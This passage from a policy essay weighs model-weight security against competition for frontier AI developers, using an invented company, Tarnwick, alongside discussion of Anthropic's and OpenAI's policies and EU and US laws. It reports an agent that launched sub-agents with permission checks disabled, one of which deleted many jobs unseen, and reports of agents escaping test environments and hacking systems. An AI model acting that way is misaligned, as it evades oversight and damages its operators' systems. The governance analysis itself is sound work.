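Releasing from fewer sites is the most direct way to address a security shortfall. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends it for a different reason: inspectors could monitor all use of a model only if its weights stayed in a few places, such as the data centre where it was trained and perhaps a few others. Using fewer sites also reduces capacity. With a sixth of the chips, Tarnwick would have to raise prices or turn customers away, so in practice it might combine a single site with access for selected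 users.

A delay helps only if Tarnwick uses the time to fix something, such as cutting the risk of theft at its hosts from 2% to 0.5%. The finished weights are still worth stealing while it waits, and the risk of theft is about 0.5% a month at one site. Only deletion removes this risk, and even then someone may already have a copy. Deletion makes sense mainly when Tarnwick can't protect the model even at a single site.

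### Keeping the strongest models internal

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful models, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates who spoke to Mills in November 2026. Some want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, though outsiders might still benefit through specific products, for example in science or mathematics. Others think the companies should stop training new models altogether.

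An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An incident at the company supports this. According to rud.is, which cites the August risk report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody was monitoring these agents, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared.

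An internal model can also be widely used. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Such heavy use requires many machines that people and software can access, so the model may be much more exposed than weights in storage.

Keeping a model internal might give attackers a stronger motive to steal it. In its August report, Anthropic says it expects theft to become more attractive as the company makes it harder to get a model's abilities in other ways, such as by training an imitation on its answers. If a model has no customers, attackers have almost no other way to get its abilities. Tarnwick's single site has a 5.9% chance of theft by a state, but if the number of attempts doubled, the chance would rise to 11.5% and the model would fail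 the condition. No one knows whether having fewer copies would reduce the risk more than a stronger motive would increase it.

*模型太强而不敢发布* (Liu, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports that part of the public sees the warnings as a familiar kind of boastful marketing. Mills's sources are also anonymous, and a company can have ordinary reasons to keep a model internal. Anthropic, for example, told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. But marketing alone doesn't explain why employees would tell a reporter they fear their executives will put profit ahead of safety.

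The fears in Mills's report are mostly about whether people can control these models. Keeping a model internal does not set a standard for protecting its weights, so Tarnwick would still have to apply its security condition.

### Publishing the weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Publishing gives everyone what a thief would take, so the decision to publish depends on whether the model is safe for anyone to have, not on the chance of theft.

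In Tarnwick's rule, publication raises every attacker's chance of getting the weights to 100%. Its analysts had also counted on a stolen model being fairly unlikely to reach people who want to kill on a large scale, and publication makes that certain too. For the smaller model, this leaves a 2.5% chance of catastrophe, or 250 times Tarnwick's tolerance. Tarnwick could keep this model at one secured site but should not publish it. (The figure would be lower if an equally capable model were already public.)

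Filters and refusals can't make a dangerous model safe to release with published weights, for the same reasons that they don't stop someone who has stolen the weights. In a footnote to its 2025 policy, Anthropic warned that a model with published weights might never pass its tests against misuse. The model itself has to lack the dangerous ability, even after a capable group has trained it further. The developer also needs a wide safety margin, since people will still be finding new ways to improve the model years later.

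How strict the condition should be is disputed. In July 2026, Kimi K3, a Chinese model with published weights, nearly matched the best American models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict such models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). Anthropic did not sign the letter.

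In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei called open models without dangerous abilities a public good and denied ever wanting a ban. He proposed mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disagreed with the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, a model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years.

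Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say closer scrutiny of open models could protect the largest companies from competition. Anthropic sells closed models, so the suspicion is reasonable. But supporters of open models don't dispute that developers lose control of published weights. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that they see this as a strength, because no single company can decide who uses the model. A test of what a model can do seems fairer than a rule based on how its developer distributes it, provided the same test applies to closed models.

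A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should protect them during testing as if it had already decided against publishing, because the test results may lead it to withhold them. If someone steals the weights in the third week of testing and the testers find a dangerous ability in the eighth, the developer can no longer keep the model from the thief.

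## Deciding what to do when competitors do not wait

The rule described so far requires a developer to hold back a model whenever the developer's security falls short, whatever other companies do. But the delay sets back only that developer, and a rival with weaker security may use the time to take the lead.

Suppose Tarnwick, the invented company, has a model that a hostile state would have a 6% chance a year of stealing. A rival with worse security is considering building an equally capable model, which the state would have a 20% chance a year of stealing. If the rival will build its model anyway, Tarnwick lowers the yearly chance that the state steals at least one model from 24.8% to 20% by holding back. But if the rival will build its model only if Tarnwick leaves it customers and money to win, holding back raises the chance from 6% to 20%. Much of the argument about competition is about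 which case is closer to the truth.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In 2025, Anthropic still described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The commitment always had an exception, and Williams and Freund describe how it grew in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023, it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the US government to act.

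The third version, published on February 24, 2026, starts from the problem behind that exception. Anthropic argued that the overall risk depends on many developers, and that if a careful one pauses while others continue, it loses its ability to do safety research and the least careful developers set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and put SL4 security only in the second group. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection, which it could lower if competitors didn't match it. It now starts from a lower level and will go higher only if others do or if it has a clear lead. This reverses the burden of proof, because Anthropic can now stay at the lower level without evidence that its rivals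 are careless.

In place of the commitment to pause, Anthropic publishes two kinds of document. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. These are not firm commitments, but Anthropic grades its progress in public and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't reach it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one such goal, set in February, of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined by January 1, 2027. The company reported reaching this goal on October 6. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the October roadmap added a plan for policies on the speed of AI development.

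The second is a Risk Report, due every three to six months, which explains the risks of Anthropic's models and why it went ahead with them. Anthropic may argue that its own models add little to a high level of risk across the industry. If it does, the report must also cover:

- how its models and protections compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected the decision
- the benefits of continuing
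- what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it themselves.

Anthropic's old policy required it to isolate or delete weights it couldn't protect, which gave it a direct reason to improve its security. Having to explain the weakness in a report is a milder consequence, and it puts pressure on a developer only if readers care.

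### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic did keep some promises to delay, in an appendix on competitors. The version dated July 8, 2026, numbered 3.4, describes three situations:

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
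| All relevant competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

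"Highly capable" here means that a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A model that could design new biological weapons but had not crossed that threshold would not trigger either promise to delay.

The appendix also leaves out a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to pause. It also expects it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in. Each promise requires clear or strong evidence, so usually none will apply when Anthropic is uncertain.

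In the first situation, Anthropic's promise to delay lasts only while it has a significant lead. A competitor that stole the model would end that lead, so poor security could release Anthropic from its promise. In the second situation, Anthropic has to match only its competitors' *overall* protection, so it could arguably make up for weaker protection of its weights with better alignment. A separate minimum for weight security would solve both problems.

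### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025. It concerns marginal risk, the risk a developer adds beyond what other developers' models already pose. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

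Requiring a developer to be more protective than a rival is a weak limit. If Tarnwick relaxed its security until its chance of theft rose from 6% to 12%, it would still be better protected than the rival, whose chance is 20%. But the chance of a theft from at least one of them would rise from 24.8% to 29.6%. The condition about overall risk could rule this out, but OpenAI doesn't say how large an increase would be "meaningful".

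The clause also makes more sense for misuse than for theft. If a rival sells access to a dangerous model with weak filters, people can get from the rival what OpenAI's filters would block, so OpenAI's filters prevent less harm. But the rival's customers don't get its weights. A theft of OpenAI's weights would add little risk only if an equally capable model's weights were already public or stolen. So a rival's weak filters are no reason for OpenAI to guard its own weights less carefully.

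The clause may change in the revision of the framework that OpenAI announced in August.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of responsible scaling policies and later led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day as the new policy, he argues that the old commitment was a mistake even for a company that cares about safety.

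One reason is that the next security target seemed too hard to meet in time. Many people understood the old policy to require protection against state programmes once models reached the next capability levels, and Anthropic's leaders thought theirs had a reasonable chance of doing so within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much.

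The commitment also put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments, because the company might have had to stop if staff found that a model had crossed one of these thresholds. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds or that the safeguards were good enough, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result.

Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would alert others to the danger. There may be a long period when a company cannot show that its model is safe but also cannot yet convince anyone else that it is dangerous. Nine months after activating ASL-3, and after a large trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused during such a period might look alarmist and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit staff.

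Karnofsky thinks the old policy had a mixed effect on security. It led Anthropic to hire more security staff and limit how fast data could leave its systems. But it may have drawn effort away from ordinary security work that protects against many kinds of attack. The Cathedral intrusion through business software eight months later is consistent with this concern.

Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research group GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they think is the best option. They note that Anthropic kept its existing protections and that its Risk Reports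 cover some internal models. They had also doubted that the company would ever pause.

### The case for keeping the commitment

A promise to pause matters most when pausing would set the developer back. Anthropic withdrew its promise when its leaders thought they might soon have to keep it, so critics can fairly ask whether it ever constrained the company. Karnofsky replies that waiting until the last possible moment would have sent a worse message. That may be true, but it doesn't answer critics who object to withdrawing the promise at all.

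The pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments doesn't settle the matter either. If employees are reluctant to report a result that would stop their company, one remedy is to no longer require the company to stop, and another is to let people outside the company judge the result.

Williams and Freund approve overall but have several concerns. A pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and they don't expect a report to get the same reaction, even if it says the risk is unacceptable. Many of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks modelled theirs on Anthropic's, and some may now weaken their commitments without adding reports of their own. Anthropic had also let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, which makes its new promises harder to trust.

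One commenter on LessWrong was more upset that Anthropic's leaders seemed to be avoiding their responsibility for getting AI regulated than that the commitment was weaker. Williams and Freund make a similar point more mildly, arguing that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for rules that bind everyone.

They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have made without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for the roadmap's safety goals, or board approval for any model above a certain capability. For weight security, a company could promise to delay a training run by up to a fixed number of weeks if its defences weren't ready. This would limit how much the company could lose by waiting, while still committing it to more than publishing a report.

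### The six-week delay

Karnofsky wrote in February that a policy like this would not lead any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own. Six months later, OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's November 30 announcement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. This delay is much closer to a security condition than OpenAI's pause, which was mostly about containing and monitoring models.

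Some news reports described Anthropic's six-week delay to address security as a delay in releasing a model. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had separately held back some releases until it had better filters against misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of another model.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because the leading US developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than 6–12 months. Investors don't seem to have minded the pause, since *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence about the cost of a longer pause, but it is some evidence that a company can afford a short one.

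In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses a model to estimate that the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continued. This is probably a slight underestimate. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and needed its chips for later stages of training anyway, which the announcement doesn't rule out.

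A loss of two or three days strengthens the case for a security condition, though it is disappointing for someone who wants AI progress to slow down. The delay is meant to protect the weights before they are worth stealing, and a developer that can do this while losing little of its lead has less reason to refuse. Research ideas and older models remain exposed in the meantime.

### A lead that can be stolen

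A developer that races ahead with weak security may speed up the competitor it most wants to stay ahead of, because a rival that steals the model's weights gets the result of the work without doing it. The competition argument usually assumes that working fast is how a developer keeps its lead, and it leaves out this risk.

Suppose Tarnwick is deciding whether to delay its next model by six months to improve security. The calculation makes these assumptions:

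- Tarnwick is nine months ahead of a rival backed by a state, the middle of Amodei's range for Chinese models.
- That rival is the only possible thief. If it steals the model, it does so as soon as training ends, and Tarnwick loses its whole lead.
- The upgrade cuts the chance of theft to 1.2%.
- The rival works at the same speed either way.
- Tarnwick cares only about its expected lead.

If Tarnwick doesn't wait and the chance of theft is 6%, its expected lead is 9 × 0.94, or about 8.5 months. If it waits and loses the full six months, its expected lead is 3 × 0.988, or about 3 months. Going ahead is clearly better for its lead.

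More generally, let *L* be the current lead, *d* the part of it that the delay costs, and *q* the chance of theft after the upgrade. The delay preserves more of the lead only if the chance of theft without the upgrade is above:

1 − (*L* − *d*)(1 − *q*) / *L*

| Lead lost through the delay | Expected lead after the delay | Chance of theft above which waiting is better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | 3.0 months | 67% |
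| Three months | 5.9 months | 34% |
| One month | 7.9 months | 12% |
| Two weeks | 8.4 months | 6% |

Tarnwick could lose much less than six months of its lead if it postpones one large run for six months and continues its research. If Lifland's estimate also describes how far a company falls behind its rivals, and the loss grows in proportion to the delay, Tarnwick would lose 9–13 days. The true figure is probably higher, because six months gives rivals time to finish larger runs. Even so, the outcome depends much more on how much lead Tarnwick loses than on how long the delay lasts. At a 6% chance of theft, postponing one run could leave Tarnwick about even, while stopping everything would leave it much worse off.

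Theft could also be much more likely than 6%. A state that made six attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, would have a 74% chance of stealing the weights. Waiting would then be better even if it shortened the lead by the full six months, provided the upgrade worked. But defences against a state's top-priority operations take years to build. If six months of work cut the chance of theft only to 40%, Tarnwick's expected lead would be 1.8 months if it waited and 2.4 months if it didn't. So a full stop preserves more of the lead only when theft is very likely and a few months of work would prevent most of it.

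On these numbers, the risk of theft weakens the competition argument but doesn't defeat it. However, the calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do. With a 6% chance of theft by a state, Tarnwick's larger model carried more than three times the risk the company would accept, and being ahead of a rival doesn't reduce that risk. A developer that goes ahead anyway should say that it is exceeding its risk tolerance to keep its lead.

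The calculation also leaves out other competitors. A full stop would delay Tarnwick relative to all of them, while a theft would only eliminate its lead over the thief. A US company three months behind would overtake Tarnwick during a six-month stop, and the state could then try to steal that company's model instead.

### What a paused developer loses

Anthropic's main reply is that a developer needs to stay near the front to study the most capable models and to influence other companies. Amodei (2026) gives an example of this influence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and those companies then tend to take more interest in the practice.

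A commenter on StanislavKrym's post framed the decision to stop alone as a bet. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then be a bad choice. The risk of theft changes this only if theft is worse than a competitor succeeding by itself, perhaps because the thief gets the model before anyone has prepared for it. If theft is no worse, even a two-thirds chance of it leaves about a 67% chance of a good outcome, which is still better than 60%. If the chance of a good outcome after a theft were 50%, stopping would be better whenever the chance of theft was above two-thirds.

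The weak point is the company's belief that it is safer than its competitors. Several companies can believe this at once, and all of them will then race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also objects that when a company leads in order to raise standards, it makes its competitors go faster. He doubts that Anthropic's standards are high enough to make up for this. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can influence others from second place, though less strongly.

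Karnofsky's argument is stronger against stopping indefinitely than against a delay of a few weeks to fix a known weakness. A company is unlikely to lose its researchers or its influence in six weeks, but it could well lose both if it had to wait years for SL5.

### Making everyone wait

If the main problem is that rivals continue, a rule that binds all of them would do more to solve it than any one company's promise. Amodei wants the US government to be able to block frontier training and releases that pose an unacceptable risk. Johnson reports that Amodei has suggested two ways to slow development: limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, or stopping them from training and deploying new models until their safeguards catch up. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. This second option would amount to a security condition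 for the whole industry. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also says it wants companies to act together with government support.

Lifland prefers limits on computing power and doubts that US rules would be enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China, so the two countries would probably need an agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the US was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the US resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

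Any slowdown that leaves out a capable state also depends on security, because that state could keep up by stealing. If all US AI companies paused for six months without improving their defences, they would lose part of their lead, and their weights would be as easy to steal as before.

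## Legal duties to secure models

A law can bind every developer that does business in a territory, including those that would never promise to wait until their security is good enough. The European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover the security of model weights. These laws mostly require developers to write a security policy and follow it. None requires developers to reach a set level of protection, such as SL3, before training.

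To work as a full security condition, a law would have to require protection for weights, cover models before release, make training or release depend on that protection, and let someone outside the company check. Existing rules do this only in part:

| Rules | Is security for weights required? | Are unreleased models covered? | Does training or release depend on it? | Who can check? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
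| EU AI Act, for companies that follow its Code of Practice | Yes, against attackers the company names | Yes under the Code, but the Act's reach is disputed | Yes, but the company decides what risk is acceptable | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | The company must publish and follow its own practices | Yes | Only if the company's own framework makes it so | The attorney general, with help from whistleblowers |
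| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | Yes | As in California | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general |
| Illinois's SB 315, mostly from 2028 | As in California | Yes | As in California | Independent auditors, a state agency and the attorney general |
| US federal government | No frontier AI statute yet | Voluntary access shortly before release | Officials have forced a withdrawal using export controls | Federal agencies |

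### The EU's rule

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115, an explanatory passage in the Act, calls for "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", lasting through the model's whole lifecycle "if appropriate". Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties, so the Act leaves room to argue about how much security a training run needs.

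The Code of Practice is more specific. Article 55 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets developers rely on such a code to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 and prove it in some other way.

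Under the security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), each company sets a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal has to include non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors", and reflect what the company's models can do now and will probably be able to do later. The chapter doesn't name states, but a company whose model could transform weapons research would struggle to argue that it didn't expect attacks from them.

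The chapter also lists measures for meeting the goal, including encrypting the weights, reviewing who has access at least every six months and keeping a register of every place that holds a copy. Such a register should have revealed the copy that an engineer at Tarnwick, the invented company, left on a research server. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the Commission's AI Office. Like RAND's scale, the chapter combines an outcome with a list of measures, but here the company chooses the outcome.

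A company has to protect a model's weights until it publishes or securely deletes them, so the duty also covers retired models in storage. The required protection can start light and increase with the model's abilities.

Under one large exemption, a company doesn't have to protect a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. For theft, this is a better test than OpenAI's marginal-risk clause, because it depends on which weights are already public. But a model can be worse overall and still be better at biology, and the exemption doesn't specify how to compare two models. It could also exempt many older models, now that Kimi K3 has come close to the best American ones.

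The chapter's rule on whether to proceed comes closest to a security condition of anything in these laws. A signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks, including the risk from theft, are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must fix the problem before proceeding. The signatory writes its own test for "acceptable", but it must use measurable tiers in most cases and leave a margin for defences that fail.

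The chapter is weaker on timing. It requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, but during training a company can rely on lighter tests unless they reveal a problem. The AI Office normally gets the report on a model, including its Security Goal and any outside security reviews, when the model goes on the market. It may learn only then that the weights had been poorly protected for months.

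Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

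Whether the Commission can use these powers on an unreleased model is disputed. In October, The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* said that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts internal testing out of reach. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, over agents that had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Those cases are about containment, but they could also settle whether the Commission can act on weak security during training.

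### The three state laws

California's SB 53 gives legal force to policies that companies used to follow voluntarily. The law, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is one such framework.

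The statute doesn't define "unreleased". It probably means "unpublished", because the law uses a separate word, "deploy", for letting other people use a model. On that reading, the duty covers the weights of models in training and of models that customers can use but not download.

SB 53 addresses internal use of models more than most company policies do. A company's framework must cover the risks of using its models internally and how it reviews its safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use. The law doesn't require a similar review before training starts or continues.

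The law also doesn't cover every danger from theft. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from storing a model, so a thief's attack with a biological weapon could count. But the risk counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a weapon, commits certain serious acts without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. If a state stole a model to speed up its own AI research, the main harm might fall outside all three, and a framework that ignored it could still comply.

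Many models may fall outside the law. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large developer as one with such a model and more than $500 million in yearly revenue. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released this year were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A company could therefore owe these duties for its largest model but not for a smaller one that is just as dangerous. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definitions.

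New York nearly went further by putting a condition on release, though a loosely worded one. The original RAISE Act would have required reasonable cybersecurity and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) cited in the act's favour. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which became law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

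The changes replaced the original rules with ones close to California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers almost the same list of topics, but it requires a description "in detail", and the office that runs it can write further rules. Its one precondition for training is that, from January 1, 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before developing or operating a frontier model in New York. The statement must list names, addresses, owners and contacts, but it need not include anything about security. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

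Illinois copied this filing requirement, and its version also starts in 2027. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) delays its framework duty until 2028. From then on, an independent auditor must check each year whether a large developer has complied with the act, including by following its own framework. The law firm Akerman notes that California and New York have no clear way yet to verify compliance.

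### When a developer has to report a theft

The California, New York and Illinois laws count unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft, as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Developers must report such an incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but they don't have to report a theft that causes no death or injury.

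All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. On a literal reading, this doesn't help much with theft, because the deadline applies only to critical safety incidents and a theft isn't one until somebody has been hurt.

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed the law with amendments that limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. There are reasons to spare officials a report about every suspicious login, but requiring harm could also exclude thefts of models. A state that steals a model and uses it quietly may never cause an injury that anyone can trace to the theft. Developers would then keep estimating the chance of theft from almost no data, even if thefts were happening.

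The EU's Code is much stricter. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the removal of weights by a person or by the model itself. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report, even if nobody has been hurt. The Code refers to breaches that the "involvement" of a model led to, which describes a model escaping better than a person stealing it, but the explicit mention of weights suggests that the drafters meant to cover both.

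### Federal power over release

The US government has no statute on frontier AI, but it has used its power over releases more forcefully than any state. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) called the result licensing in practice.

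This power has two drawbacks for protecting weights. Withdrawing a model cuts off its customers but doesn't prevent theft, since the weights presumably stay on the company's servers. Thirty days is also short. Tarnwick had a dangerous model for seven months before releasing it, so officials would first have seen it after six months.

It is also hard for a developer to plan two years of security work around a standard it can't read. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

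Congress is considering clearer rules. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three major proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. None had passed as of December 4.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator made good security a requirement for approval, release would depend on security. A company that kept its model internal might never have to apply.

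The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, could apply earlier in a model's development. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see a weakness during training, and it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. That liability would give companies a reason to contain their models, but it may not cover a thief's deliberate use of a stolen model. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

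### One training run under each law

Suppose Tarnwick has €2 billion in yearly turnover, has signed the EU's Code and is training a model large enough to be covered by the state laws, all of which are in force. The training run costs $78 million, spread evenly over 120 days. On day 50, a checkpoint passes the virus test. Tarnwick's published framework requires SL3 for such a model and requires training to stop until SL3 is in place, which will take until day 70. Tarnwick keeps training anyway.

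Stopping would have left about $13 million of computing time unused if Tarnwick had no other work for the chips. In California, Tarnwick has broken its duty to follow its framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million. That is far less than the halt would have cost, unless a court counts each of the 20 days as a separate violation. New York's maximum is also $1 million for a first violation, but $3 million for each later one. In both states, the act punishes breaking a framework with a fine rather than an order to stop the run.

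The attorney general would also have to find out about the breach, and Tarnwick publishes its framework but not the state of its security. An employee who manages these risks could report the breach, and California's law protects them from retaliation. In Illinois, the auditor would probably notice it, but perhaps not until months after the training run had ended.

Tarnwick has also broken the EU's Code, because the risk wasn't acceptable by Tarnwick's own criteria. If the Commission decided this violated Article 55, it could fine Tarnwick up to €60 million, enough to make the halt cheaper. But the Commission might learn of the breach only from the report at release, at least 50 days after the weakness was fixed. If Tarnwick never released the model, it could argue that the Act didn't apply. No federal statute would have required Tarnwick to stop either.

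Suppose Tarnwick deletes the halt from its framework on day 49. The state laws allow a company to change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public might not hear of the change until day 79. Training through the gap is then no longer a breach. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and the statute's text did not require the company to keep that commitment. The EU's Code makes this harder because Tarnwick would have to justify its new criteria to the AI Office, though it would write the justification itself.

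If the law required developers to reach SL3 before training such a model, a developer could not escape the duty by rewriting its framework. A regulator could ask for evidence before day 50 and order a halt if the developer did not provide it. But someone has to choose the level and keep it up to date, and a legislature is badly placed to do either. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to set the standards, including minimum safety measures, and hold companies to them.

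Akerman compares Illinois's approach to securities law, which makes companies disclose the facts and leaves the public to judge them. Disclosure works tolerably for investors, who can sell their shares, but people who might die in an attack using a stolen model have no similar way to avoid the risk.

Enforcing only what companies write also rewards vagueness. Tarnwick broke the law because its framework was precise. A rival that promised only "appropriate" security, and made no promise to halt training, could have trained the same model behind the same defences without obviously breaking the law. Legislators could correct much of this by requiring every framework to state a security level and specify what happens to training if the company falls short of it. They would not have to choose the level themselves. They could also require 30 days' notice before a company weakens its framework,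 instead of allowing notice up to 30 days afterwards. The change Tarnwick made on day 49 would then have taken effect on day 79, nine days after SL3 was ready.

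## Judging from outside whether a developer complies

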